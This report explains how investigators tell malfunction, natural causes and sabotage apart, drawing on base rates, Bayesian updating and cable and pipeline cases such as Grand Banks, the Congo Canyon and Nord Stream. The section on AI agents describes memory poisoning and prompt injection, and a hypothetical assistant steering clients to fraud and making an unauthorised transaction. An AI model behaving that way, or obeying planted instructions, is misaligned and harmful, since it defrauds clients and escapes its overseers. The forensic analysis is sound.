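# Telling malfunction, natural causes and sabotage apart when autonomous systems fail

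## What has to be told apart, and how investigators weigh the evidence

Undersea cables, drones, uncrewed survey craft and AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) do much of their work where nobody is watching. When one fails, people have to reconstruct the cause from whatever traces remain. In one invented case, an uncrewed survey vehicle is mapping the seabed along a cable route 200 kilometres offshore. Its signal stops shortly after two in the morning, with no warning message. The only ship within ten kilometres flies a foreign flag, and nobody aboard answers the radio. The government that owns the vehicle wants to know whether this was an attack.

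Investigators have to establish what physically happened, such as whether the battery died, the hull flooded or something cut the radio link. They also have to establish why it happened, which is the causal finding. If someone caused it, they need to find out who, and on whose behalf. This is called attribution, and it requires different evidence.

People mix these questions up partly because the answers can come in any order. When a cable breaks, investigators often identify the ship first. The International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI) describes how surveyors compare a chart with ships' recorded tracks to see which vessel was crossing the cable when it failed. The tracks come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. Surveyors also check the seabed for scars from an anchor or fishing gear. They can identify a ship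 this way without knowing what its crew intended.

When a machine without AI fails, the cause can be a malfunction, a natural event or sabotage. A malfunction is an unintended failure caused by a defect, wear or error in the system or its upkeep. A natural cause is something in the surroundings, such as a landslide, a storm or ice. Sabotage is damage that someone intended, whether or not a state ordered it. Carelessness counts as malfunction, so if an anchor slips from a badly secured winch and tears up a cable, the cause is a malfunction aboard the ship, even if the damage looks deliberate.

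Even the person best placed to know can mistake the cause of an incident. In 2002 the container ship *Aconcagua* cut three transatlantic cables with a dragging anchor on its way from Philadelphia to New York. The captain had noticed the ship losing speed in a gale and blamed the wind, an explanation that fitted everything he could see. *Damage to Submarine Cables from Dragged Anchors* (2025), by the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), the cable industry's protection body, describes the case. Investigators found that the crew had secured the anchor winch with its brake alone and had not used the chain stopper.

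### Why remote and contested places make it hard

Police investigating a road accident can usually interview a witness and recover the wreck, but investigators of an accident at sea may go years with neither. Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in stormy weather on 1 June 2009, with 228 people aboard. Its two flight recorders carried acoustic beacons. Crews on ships listened for them for 31 days, until the batteries should have run out, but heard nothing. Searchers found the wreckage on 3 April 2011, almost two years after the loss, with the help of a probability map by Stone and colleagues, who describe their work in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

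The party under suspicion often holds the best evidence. In the invented case, the foreign ship's radar picture and deck log might quickly settle the matter, but its owner has little reason to hand them over. Parties with nothing to hide also restrict access to their records. Cable owners treat route and fault data as confidential, and ICPC (2026) releases its analysis of fault causes only in anonymised form, to people who apply for it.

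An attacker can make the causes of a failure harder to tell apart by choosing a method that looks like an accident. *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026) sorts threats by source and intent, and singles out "grey zone" activity, meaning hostile acts short of war that their sponsors can plausibly deny. Off most coasts, a dragged anchor is the obvious disguise because careless crews drag anchors over cables every week.

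People in a tense setting are more likely to read an error as a deliberate act, according to an essay on The Forge, an Australian Defence website. The essay's example is Iran Air flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, working with the ship's automated Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States called it an accident. Iranian leaders called it deliberate aggression, and still bring it up. Both sides agreed on what had happened and who had fired, and disagreed only about why.

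### What autonomy adds

Investigators could question the *Aconcagua*'s captain, and his report of lost speed was a clue even though he was wrong about the wind. An uncrewed vehicle has no one aboard to question, so investigators work from the messages it sent, which stop at the critical moment, and its onboard log if anyone can recover it. Many vehicles also follow a stored routine once they lose contact, such as surfacing or heading for home, so the wreck may lie far from where the trouble began.

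AI agents bring in a fourth possible cause, which has no real counterpart in a cable or a pump: misaligned conduct, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model's own dispositions, with no attacker and no broken component. (Nature, on the other hand, mostly drops out, since a landslide does not make software send money to a stranger.)

Misaligned conduct is easy to confuse with an attack. If an agent keeps notes to consult later, an intruder can plant false content in them, and the agent then does harm while apparently following its own judgement. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) argues that an auditor who sees only the session logs cannot tell such an attack from a misaligned model. The distinction matters because each cause needs a different repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that operators may retrain a model when they should have quarantined its memory. Retraining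 leaves the planted note in place.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a hypothetical incident of this kind. An AI assistant at a financial advisory firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and some weeks later triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, corrupted an entry in its document store, or put hostile instructions in a prompt. Or the developer may have changed the model in an update, or the check on its transaction tool may have been too weak. Clients would see the same bad advice whatever the cause. Even the company that owns the model may not find the cause quickly. Anthropic revised its own account of why its Claude models had attacked real systems in 2026.

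### How often each cause occurs

Before looking at the evidence in a case, an investigator needs to know the base rate, which is how often each cause produces this kind of failure in general. Undersea telecommunications cables have a usable record because repair ships go out to nearly every break and their trips are counted.

ICPC reports roughly 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide in its *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026, updated in May). In the cable trade, "fault" means any damage, whatever the cause. Other counts are similar. Stronge (2025), in *Is It Sabotage?*, gives an average of 199 a year from 2010 to 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, reports over 170 repairs in 2025 on its *Submarine cable resilience* page. The number of faults has held steady while the network has grown from about 1 million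 kilometres in 2014 to about 1.7 million in 2025.

ICPC attributes 70–80% of faults to accidental human activity, mainly fishing and ships' anchors, and the rest to natural hazards or technical failure. Theft, vandalism and cases where nobody could verify intent together make up less than 1%, or at most one or two a year. ICPC has no data on state sabotage and believes, "anecdotally", that nobody has verified a case since the Second World War.

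These figures are less certain than they look. ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) attributes 40% of faults to fishing and 25% to anchoring, 65% in total. Elsewhere it puts the share caused by people at over 80%, and in another passage at 40–70% of known incidents. ICPC has attributed about 30% of faults, or some 60 a year, to dragged anchors alone. Part of the disagreement may come from how each count treats unexplained faults.

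The share of cable faults attributed to natural causes is the one most affected by how unexplained faults are counted. In *The diversity, frequency and severity of natural hazard impacts*, Bricheno, Yeo and colleagues (2024) analysed an industry database of 5,817 faults from 1965 to 2019. They removed every fault that repairers had attributed to people or technical failure, which left 1,473 (25%) that could be natural. The common claim that natural causes account for a quarter of cable faults comes from figures like this one. But 62% of those 1,473 faults are labelled "unknown". Without them, about 560 remain, a little under 10% of all faults.

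Repair crews assign the labels when they haul the cable up and have little time for analysis. Bricheno and colleagues compared the records with modelled wave heights and found 98 faults that coincided with exceptionally high waves and were strong candidates for storm damage. Crews had recorded some of these as "unknown" and others as chafing or a problem with the cable. The researchers also describe a fault that could easily have been wrongly blamed on a storm. In September 2006 a cable failed off Japan in 45 metres of water just after the super typhoon Ioke had passed, in swell strong enough to shift pebbles on the seabed. The detailed repair report attributed the failure to a high-voltage blowout inside a joint, so the storm was probably a coincidence.

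Base rates are calculated from earlier findings, so they include any errors in those findings. For years, repairers blamed fishing for many cable faults that anchors had caused, and the industry learned how many only when ship-tracking (AIS) data became widely available. Sabotage figures are particularly prone to such errors because a successful deniable attack is recorded as an accident. Only one or two sabotage cases are recorded each year, so correcting a handful of misclassified attacks would multiply the figure several times.

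An investigator also has to pick the right base rate. Fishing and anchoring damage happens overwhelmingly in water less than 200 metres deep, while earthquakes and submarine landslides break cables at any depth, so the starting odds for a break at 3,000 metres should be very different from those for one at 40 metres. ICPC notes that anchors are the typical cause in the Baltic, where trawling does less of the damage than elsewhere. It has no global figures for power cables. A worldwide average over peaceful decades may also be a poor guide to one strait in a bad year. Malcolm and Chapsos interviewed British officials and industry representatives and found that the two groups see the threat differently, with some worried about treating too much of it as a security matter. Such a difference is roughly what one would expect if one group starts from the repair statistics and the other from what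 a hostile state might do next.

### Bayes' rule, with an invented example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with the evidence of a case. Its odds form compares two explanations, A and B, in the light of a piece of evidence E:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The odds of A over B after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under A divided by its probability under B. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it may be.

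In the survey vehicle example, past losses of such vehicles suggest a 70% chance of malfunction, 25% of a natural cause and 5% of sabotage. All the numbers here are invented. The table shows how these probabilities change with three pieces of evidence: the abrupt silence, the foreign ship close by, and a log, recovered some weeks later, showing that the battery had been slowly declining.

| | Malfunction | Natural cause | Sabotage |
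|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Likelihood of an abrupt silence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability after the silence | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| Likelihood of a foreign ship close by | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the ship | 31% | 16% | 53% |
| Likelihood of a slow battery decline in the log | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Probability after the log | 89% | 5% | 6% |

Every update multiplies each probability by its likelihood, then divides the products by their total so that the three probabilities add up to 100%. For the silence, the products are 0.14, 0.075 and 0.03, which total 0.245, and 0.03 divided by 0.245 is 12%.

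On the first morning, with two facts known, sabotage is the leading explanation at about 53%, and anyone who had to act then would have acted on that figure. Once the log is recovered, the probability falls to about 6%. The odds of sabotage against malfunction start at 1 to 14. The silence multiplies them by 3, the ship multiplies them by 8, and the log divides them by 25, which leaves them at about 1 to 15, close to where they began.

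The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If sabotage began at 1%, closer to the cable record, with malfunction at 73% and nature at 26%, the silence and the ship would raise it to only about 18%. Two honest analysts can differ by 35 points over the same ship because they started from different figures, and studying the ship further will not resolve the disagreement.

Some of the likelihoods can be checked. The 0.1 for a foreign ship under an innocent explanation is an estimate of how often one passes that close on an ordinary night, which AIS records would show. Others rest on judgement. When Stone and colleagues published their search method for flight 447, the statistician A. H. Welsh suggested that they perhaps did not need subjective probabilities, because they had data from nine broadly similar cases. Stone and colleagues replied in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on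 the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that the nine cases helped but could not have produced the map without judgement. An investigator of a single strange loss probably cannot avoid judgement either. Writing the judgements down lets colleagues challenge them one at a time.

The arithmetic also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is fixed, meaning that seeing one does not make another more or less likely. If this is false, multiplying the ratios counts some of the evidence twice. For example, suppose a second agency reports the foreign ship, but both agencies took the sighting from the same AIS feed. If an analyst treats the second report as fresh evidence with the same likelihoods, the calculated probability of sabotage rises from 53% to 90%, even though the report adds no new information.

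This kind of error could have done harm in the search for Flight 447. Welsh (2014), in the published discussion of the paper, observed that the ships listening for the beacons seem to have covered the crash site, but the beacons were dead. Had later searchers ruled out that area as already searched, they would not have found the aircraft. Silence is strong evidence only if the beacons would have been working, and two beacons are not much better than one if the same impact can destroy both. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a one-in-five chance of failing. If they fail independently, both are dead one time in 25, so silence cuts the odds that the wreck is there by a factor of 25, compared with only 5 if they always fail together.

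An adversary can also create dependence by tampering with evidence, so the likelihood of a piece of evidence depends partly on who has held it. The log in the example is strong evidence against sabotage because a sabotaged vehicle would rarely also have a dying battery. But if the foreign ship had picked up the vehicle first and its crew had had time to write a false log, the likelihood of finding such a log under sabotage might be 0.3 instead of 0.02. The probability of sabotage would then be about 49%, hardly lower than before the log was found.

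The same reasoning explains why imitation works. If an attacker drags an anchor just as a negligent crew would, the traces are about as probable under sabotage as under an accident. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the odds stay near the base rate, which heavily favours an accident. Evidence the attacker did not control, such as a message to the captain or a payment, can still shift the odds. An innocent-looking trace that fits a disguise and an accident equally well is not evidence of a disguise.

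### Three kinds of inquiry, and the proof each needs

How certain investigators need to be depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Safety investigations aim to prevent a repeat and assign no blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets this rule for air accidents, and the International Maritime Organization's casualty code does the same for ships. The US National Transportation Safety Board states its conclusion as a "probable cause", a deliberately modest term. If a corroded connector probably failed, every operator should replace that connector, even if the failure couldn't be proved in court. Many countries also restrict the use of witness statements from safety inquiries in court, which makes witnesses more willing to admit mistakes. These investigations can be slow. Annex 13 calls for a final report within twelve months if possible, but investigators often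 miss that target.

A criminal investigation has to show that a particular person did a particular thing with a guilty state of mind. In most common-law courts the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to express that as a percentage, but commentators who do tend to say 90% or more. Article 113 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to make it an offence to break an undersea cable wilfully or through culpable negligence, so a prosecutor who cannot prove sabotage may still have a case over a badly secured anchor. But the article covers only ships flying a state's own flag and people under its jurisdiction, so the country whose cable was broken may have nobody it can try.

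Intelligence services advise people who must decide soon. They can use intercepted calls and secret sources that no court will see, and they need not reach a verdict, but they should state honestly how likely they think their conclusions are. The US intelligence community has a fixed vocabulary for this, in which "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, "very likely" 80–95% and "very unlikely" 5–20%. Analysts state separately how much confidence they have in their sources.

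The invented vehicle illustrates how the three standards differ. On the first morning, with sabotage at 53%, an intelligence analyst can truthfully tell the minister that sabotage is a roughly even chance, but a safety board would not name a cause and a prosecutor would have no case. After the log puts malfunction at 89%, the analyst calls malfunction very likely, the safety board can probably publish, and a prosecutor holding a foreign captain would have to release him.

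AI incidents do not yet fit this scheme well. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what an investigator can conclude, and how confidently, depends first on access. The model's developer has the weights (the model's learned parameters) and the training data, so it can in principle produce a detailed causal report that others can reproduce. The firm that deployed the model has logs and prompts, and can usually offer a probable cause. An outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs, which support only low-confidence findings about behaviour, and these are the hardest to get admitted in court. The regulator therefore has the weakest evidence even though it most needs findings that can survive a legal challenge, and the developer that holds the strongest evidence may itself be at fault.

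## Cables broken by the seabed: Grand Banks 1929 and West Africa 2020 to 2024

When investigators find no ship near a broken cable, they may conclude by elimination that the cause was natural, but that conclusion depends on how well they looked for ships. The finding is much firmer if they have evidence that a landslide would produce and that an anchor, a saboteur or a bad joint would not. Geologists did not assemble such evidence for the 1929 cable breaks off Newfoundland until 1952.

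### Grand Banks, 1929

At 15:32 Eastern Standard Time on 18 November 1929, an earthquake of magnitude 7.2 shook the continental slope south of Newfoundland. It set off a tsunami that killed 28 people, and twelve transatlantic telegraph cables broke in 28 places. Doxsee's *The Grand Banks Earthquake of November 18, 1929* lists the cable companies' figures for the position and depth of every break, and the times of 23. The companies could time the breaks accurately because a telegraph line goes dead when it breaks.

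Six cables failed within about a minute of the shock. *The 1929 Grand Banks earthquake, slump and turbidity current* describes sonar surveys showing that the seabed there had slumped, up to 100 km from the epicentre. The other six cables kept working after the shock and then failed one at a time.

| Cable | First failure (EST) | Time after the earthquake | Latitude of the break | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
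| Saint Pierre–Cape Cod | 15:46 | 14 min | 44°20′ N | 2,100 m |
| New York–Bay Roberts | 16:31 | 59 min | 43°37′ or 43°15′ N | 3,700 or 4,000 m |
| Cape Cod–Brest | 18:35 | 3 h 3 min | 42°05′ N | 4,400 m |
| New York–Fayal (French) | 00:33 | 9 h 1 min | 40°28′ or 40°30′ N | 5,100 or 5,500 m |
| Halifax–Fayal | 01:50 | 10 h 18 min | 40°02′ or 40°00′ N | 5,300 or 5,800 m |
| New York–Fayal (Western Union) | 04:49 | 13 h 17 min | 39°29′ N | 5,100 m |

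Doxsee thought that a strip of ocean floor had sunk between two faults, and suggested that an aftershock half an hour earlier might account for the 18:35 break. The recovered cable ends looked pulled apart, which fits a sinking seabed. But a sinking seabed would not explain why the cables failed in strict order from north to south over 13 hours. Six cables can fail in 720 orders, and only one runs from north to south.

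In 1952 the American geologists Bruce Heezen and Maurice Ewing proposed that a single turbidity current had cut all six cables. In their account, the earthquake shook sediment loose, and the sediment mixed with water into a cloud denser than the surrounding sea, which ran down the slope like an avalanche. If they were right, the current's speed could be calculated from the times of the breaks and the positions of the cables on a chart.

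Take the second and third cables in the table. The Bay Roberts cable failed at 16:31 and the Brest cable at 18:35, which is 2 hours 4 minutes later, or 2.07 hours. The breaks lay at 43°15′ N, 56°07′ W and at 42°05′ N, 55°30′ W. They are 1°10′ of latitude apart, and a degree of latitude is about 111 km, so the north–south distance is 130 km. They are also 37′ of longitude apart. A degree of longitude is only about 82 km this far north, so the east–west distance is 50 km. By Pythagoras:

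√(130² + 50²) ≈ 139 km, and 139 km ÷ 2.07 h ≈ 67 km/h, or about 19 m/s

The method uses only the interval between two breaks, so it doesn't depend on where or when the slide began. However, the Bay Roberts cable parted in two places, and the recorded time is that of whichever break happened first. If the break at 43°37′ N came first instead, the distance is 172 km and the speed 83 km/h. Heezen and Ewing put the top speed higher still, at 55 knots (about 100 km/h). *The 1929 Grand Banks earthquake, slump and turbidity current* lowered the estimated maximum to 67 km/h, and Stevenson, Feldens and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the sediment concentration of a giant submarine gravity flow*, use nearly the same figure. The flow slowed as the seabed levelled out, covering the next 179 km, from the Brest cable to the French Fayal cable, in just under six hours, or 30 km/h.

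Even the lowest estimate for the first leg is 36 knots, far faster than any ship could drag an anchor or grapnel, let alone through 4 km of water. This rules out a ship as the cause, even if no one knows where the ships were that night.

The flow also left traces on the seabed. Stevenson and colleagues used sediment cores, sonar and a submersible dive to map how high it had scoured the valley walls. On the dive, the rock was bare and angular up to 230 metres above the valley floor, and animals lived on the rock above that height. The source of the flow's sediment is still an open question. According to *Late-stage mass-wasting in the wake of the 1929 Grand Banks earthquake* (1990), the debris flows mapped on the upper slope came after the fast current, so they cannot have supplied its sediment, and much of it must have come from elsewhere. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the case that a turbidity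 current cut the cables.

### The Congo Canyon, from 2020

The Congo River empties into the head of a submarine canyon that runs more than 1,000 km out to sea. Telegraph companies laid cables across the canyon between 1883 and 1937 and kept losing them in years when the river flooded heavily, according to *Submarine Cable Protection and the Environment* (Clare, 2025). Nobody recognised turbidity currents as the cause until the 1950s.

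A sediment flow cut two telecommunications cables on 14–16 January 2020, when researchers happened to have instruments in the canyon. *Longest sediment flows yet measured show how major rivers connect efficiently* (Talling, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes eleven moorings at depths of 1,560 to 4,730 metres, with profilers that measure water speed from sound echoes. Smaller flows had already broken three moorings, and this one tore loose the remaining eight in turn. It ran for more than 1,130 km, and its front sped up from 5.2 to 8.0 m/s. The team recovered the data from nine moorings after they had surfaced and drifted off.

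This evidence of a natural cause is about as direct as it can be, because the flow that cut the cables also passed a series of measuring instruments. The researchers looked for a trigger and found no earthquake at the time and no clear link to wave height, but the river had peaked three weeks earlier in a one-in-50-year flood. The cables had not broken in the previous 18 years, a period with no comparable flood. Further flows cut cables in March 2020, April 2021 and January 2022. Three of the four flows, counting the first, came at spring tides.

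The link between the floods and the cable breaks is weaker than it sounds. The breaks came three weeks to four and a half months after the flood peaks, and spring tides come about every two weeks, so many unrelated breaks would also seem to fit.

Flows tend to destroy instruments in their path, so Kunath, Talling and colleagues used seismometers 0.5 to 3 km to the side of the channel's centre line to record the seabed shaking (*Ocean-bottom seismometers reveal surge dynamics in Earth's longest-runout sediment flows*, 2025). For the March 2020 flow, they tracked the direction of the shaking as surges went by, which gave an average speed of 5.6 m/s. Arrival times at successive stations gave 5.7 m/s.

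Clare counts more than 16 cable faults in the canyon since 2020, yet some cables survived flows that broke others. The flows dig deep into the seabed in some places and hardly at all in others, and the cables most at risk lie near steep steps in the channel floor. Without the seabed surveys, an analyst might take an intact cable between two broken ones as a sign of deliberate targeting.

### Ivory Coast, March 2024

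On 14 March 2024 four cables failed off Ivory Coast. The Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024) names them as ACE, SAT-3, WACS and MainOne. A network-monitoring firm initially placed the damage at or near the cables' landing points, as The Maritime Executive reported, but the breaks were about 107 km offshore. Tomé and Belson (2024), in *Undersea cable failures cause Internet disruptions for multiple African countries*, saw outages spread from north to south, starting in The Gambia, Guinea and Liberia at about 05:00 UTC and reaching Nigeria and its neighbours at about 10:30. This sequence is a different kind of evidence from the one at Grand Banks, though it looks similar, because a country goes offline when its networks run out of other routes, which may be hours after a cable breaks.

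MainOne, the company that runs one of the cables, told customers that the fault lay about 3 km down, so it had "immediately ruled out" anchors, fishing and drilling. It blamed some kind of seismic activity and thought intent unlikely "given the location and cable depth". The depth is good evidence against damage by careless crews, but weaker evidence against sabotage by a state that owns deep-sea equipment. MainOne's explanation also still relies on eliminating other causes.

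In *Hydroacoustic Signals Recorded by CTBTO Network Suggest a Possible Submarine Landslide* (2025), Ingale, Parnell-Turner and colleagues looked for positive evidence of a landslide using underwater microphones near Ascension Island, about 1,800 km from the canyon. The microphones belong to a network that monitors for secret nuclear tests. The team found seven candidate signals and discarded six, some because the sound reached the southern microphones before the northern ones and some because it came from the north-west. One discarded signal arrived at 04:47 on 14 March, a minute after the recorded break at 04:46, but it came from the wrong direction, and sound from the canyon takes about 20 minutes to reach Ascension.

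The signal the researchers kept dates from 12 March. Differences in its arrival time at three microphones gave a bearing of 38.9° ± 4.6°, which lines up with the steep-sided Trou Sans Fond Canyon, where the cables broke. No seismometer on land recorded the signal, so it probably came from the sea. The researchers found nothing like it in the rest of the 16-day search. They concluded that a landslide near the coast had set off a turbidity current, which reached the cables about 44 hours later.

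The 44-hour delay is the weak point in the case for a landslide. Covering 115 km in that time takes an average speed of only 0.72 m/s, while flows known to have cut cables moved at 1.8 to 20 m/s. Ingale and colleagues answer that the flow may have picked up speed on the way, but in the Congo Canyon, flows that started at less than 4 m/s slowed down. The bearing is also limited evidence. If the seven signals had come from random directions, there would be roughly a 17% chance that at least one pointed at the suspected canyon, so the direction alone multiplies the odds of a landslide by six at most. Perhaps the noise of 12 March was something else and a later slide went unheard.

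A landslide or turbidity current is still by far the most likely cause, mainly because four cables failed together in a deep, steep canyon. Ingale and colleagues say that a sonar survey must find the fresh scar to confirm the cause. Break times could also help. MainOne logged its fault at 07:43, three hours after the 04:46 break. If these were two different cables, the distance between the breaks would give the speed of the flow, as it did off Newfoundland. But the cable owners hold the exact positions, and Ingale and colleagues had to rely on a private communication for the location. On 30 April, when repairs were due to finish, McLeod (2024) still described the seismic event as "suspected" in *Severed West African internet cables repaired*. The microphone study came out almost a year after the breaks.

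### The Red Sea, February 2024

Three cables failed in the Red Sea on 24 February, three weeks before the Ivory Coast failures. On 18 February the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* with a missile. The crew dropped one anchor and abandoned the ship, which then drifted. Insurance Journal's *Houthi-Sunk Ship Seen as Likely Cause of Severed Red Sea Cables* (2024) quotes White House spokesman John Kirby, who said on 6 March that the dragging anchor had "most likely" cut the cables.

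The Houthis denied responsibility and blamed American and British naval forces. The United States was fighting the Houthis at the time, so its account alone would be weak evidence. Fortune (2024) describes a Wired analysis that compared satellite images with the times the cables went offline and also pointed to the anchor, though not conclusively. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, notes that an anchor cut three Red Sea cables in February 2012. It also says one of the three cables damaged in 2024 had been out of service since the previous December, so the damage to it caused no new outage that anyone could time.

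Seacom, which owns part of one of the cables, called anchor dragging "plausible" and said only a repair ship could confirm it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Red Sea underwater data cables cut as Houthi attacks continue* (2024). Two weeks after the break, Seacom was still waiting for permits to start the repair.

If the anchor broke the cables, the case is hard to classify. The Houthis meant to hit the ship, but there is no public evidence that anyone meant to break the cables. The cable damage was not natural and belongs with accidents, although "malfunction" is an odd word for it, since the crew dropped anchor and fled a missile strike. A repair statistician can reasonably record it as another dragged anchor, while a government deciding how to respond to the Houthis can reasonably count it as damage from their attacks. If an intercepted message showed that Houthi commanders had expected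 the drifting ship to foul the cables, the case would become sabotage, even though the physical evidence would be the same.

### What marks a natural break, and how it can mislead

The order of the breaks is persuasive mainly when the speed at which they progressed is also known, because a ship crossing several cables would also break them in order. Off Newfoundland the speed ruled out a ship, but the Congo flows moved at 10 to 16 knots, which an ordinary cargo ship can match. In the Congo and off Ivory Coast, depth is stronger evidence against a ship, because an anchor chain is usually a few hundred metres long and the cables lay thousands of metres down. In the shallow parts of the Red Sea or the Baltic, depth can't rule out an anchor.

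Data from sensors that neither the cable owner nor a suspect controls is harder to dispute, and so is evidence the repair crew finds on the seabed. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* reports that after the 2021 eruption on St Vincent, the crew found several metres of new sediment on one damaged cable and fresh tree debris around it. The cable had failed at 20:29, during a period of explosions.

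Timing is the easiest part of a natural break for an attacker to copy. Anyone can read a storm forecast, a tide table or a flood gauge. A saboteur who cut a single cable in a canyon a few weeks after a flood would leave a break at the right depth, with a plausible trigger and no sequence of breaks to check. Storms are especially good cover because they also make crews drag anchors by accident. In the case of the cargo ship *Vezhen*, Swedish prosecutors attributed a Baltic cable break in January 2025 partly to the weather. People can also mistakenly blame storms for equipment faults, as nearly happened with the blown joint off Japan in 2006.

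To expose sabotage disguised as flow damage, investigators would have to show that no flow had passed, which requires instruments that would have detected one. The Congo seismometers recorded hours of shaking from the flows that cut the cables, but the attached microphones did not detect the flows.

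## Two damaged pipelines: Nord Stream 2022 and Balticconnector 2023

In September 2022, explosions tore open Nord Stream 1 and 2, which carried gas under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. In October 2023, Balticconnector, another Baltic gas pipeline, ruptured between Finland and Estonia. Investigators found the physical cause of both failures within weeks. The damage to Nord Stream proved that it was deliberate, but no suspect was publicly known for nearly two years. Finnish police named a ship in the Balticconnector case in nine days, but three years later nobody has established whether its crew damaged the pipeline on purpose.

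### The evidence that someone blew up Nord Stream

At 02:03 on 26 September 2022 seismometers recorded a sharp jolt south-east of the Danish island of Bornholm, and the operator of Nord Stream 2 saw the pressure in one line fall from 105 bar to 7 bar. They recorded a second jolt north-east of the island at 19:03. Sweden's national seismic network put the magnitudes at 1.9 and 2.3.

Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault and sends out strong waves that shake the ground sideways. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its record starts abruptly and consists mostly of compression waves. A station on Bornholm recorded a continuous hiss after each jolt, probably from escaping gas. Swedish seismologists said publicly the next day that the jolts were explosions.

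The seismic records alone didn't prove sabotage. A pipe full of high-pressure gas releases a lot of energy if it bursts on its own, and the Baltic seabed is littered with munitions from the Second World War. But neither a spontaneous burst nor an old munition easily explains what surveyors found. Radio Hamburg's *Prozess um Nord-Stream-Anschlag wird nicht eingestellt* reports four leaks on three of the four lines, all from one day.

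Physical evidence showed that the Nord Stream pipelines had been sabotaged. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reviewed this evidence in *StB 60/25* (2025), when it rejected a suspect's appeal against detention. Research ships and diving robots had found the lines torn open over stretches of up to several hundred metres, and the pattern of damage pointed to charges fixed to the outside of the pipes. Metal recovered from the sites carried traces of RDX and HMX, explosives used almost exclusively by the military. The HMX points away from leftover wartime munitions, which mostly contained TNT mixtures, because it came into wide use only after the war. Swedish prosecutors had already announced on 18 November 2022, 53 days after the blasts, that they had found explosive residue and that this was gross sabotage.

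An early estimate of the explosives used on Nord Stream was far too high. Denmark and Sweden told the UN Security Council that each blast probably corresponded to several hundred kilograms of explosive. Prosecutors now allege at least four bombs of 14 to 27 kilograms each, according to Newsday's *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). Gas bursting from the pipelines probably accounts for much of the difference. The error affected attribution because a bomb of several hundred kilograms suggests a navy with a submarine or a large ship, while divers can handle 27 kilograms from a small boat.

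### The accusations of the first weeks

Within a day, an adviser to Ukraine's president called the leaks a Russian terrorist attack, and several Western governments also suspected Russia. Four days after the blasts, Vladimir Putin blamed "the Anglo-Saxons". In late October, Russia's defence ministry accused the British navy, and Britain denied it. The following February, the American journalist Seymour Hersh published an article, based on one anonymous source, that blamed US Navy divers. The US government denied it.

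Some evidence pointed to Russia. Four days before the blasts, a Danish patrol boat had photographed the SS-750, a Russian submarine-rescue ship that carries a small submarine, near the site. This evidence has the same weakness as the foreign ship in the invented example above, since Russian naval vessels often pass Bornholm. People also noticed that one line of Nord Stream 2 had survived and that Putin soon offered to send gas through it. A state might spare a line on purpose, but divers working at 70 to 80 metres might also put two charges on the same pipe by mistake.

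Nobody has published physical evidence that ties Russia, Britain or the United States to the explosives used on Nord Stream. The accusations relied mostly on motive and capability, and several states had both. In March 2023 Russia asked the UN Security Council for an international inquiry and got three votes out of fifteen. The same month, German and American media reported that investigators were looking at a rented yacht and a pro-Ukrainian group, which hardly anyone had mentioned in the first weeks after the explosions.

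### From a yacht to a trial in Hamburg

Sweden, Denmark and Germany each opened an inquiry. Sweden and Denmark established the cause but closed their inquiries without accusing anyone. Sweden declined to join a formal joint team, citing the secrecy of its material. It closed its case on 7 February 2024 because it had found no sign that Sweden or its citizens were involved and concluded that it had no jurisdiction. It passed its material to Germany. Danish police closed their case on 26 February, satisfied that the sabotage was deliberate but seeing insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark.

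The blasts happened in the Danish and Swedish economic zones, outside any state's territory. Germany claimed jurisdiction because the pipelines ended at Lubmin, on its coast, so part of the harm occurred there.

German investigators focused on the *Andromeda*, a sailing yacht that a middleman had chartered for several weeks that September. The BGH describes a crew of seven: a skipper, an explosives expert, four deep-sea divers and a coordinator. The middleman had insisted on a boat without AIS tracking. The crew kept no logbook, showed forged Bulgarian identity cards when Polish border guards checked them in the port of Kolberg, and never asked for their deposit back. Witnesses saw diving gear come off the yacht when it returned.

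In January 2023 investigators found RDX and HMX below deck on the yacht, especially on the cabin table. *BKA-Experte* (2026) reports that a federal police expert told the Hamburg court the explosives on the yacht and at the pipelines were of the same types. Many armed forces use both, so the match can't identify a batch or an army. It is still strong evidence about the yacht, because holiday charter boats don't ordinarily carry either. The main weakness is that investigators searched the yacht about four months after its return. According to BGH, nobody rented it in between, which makes later contamination less likely but doesn't rule out that someone planted the traces.

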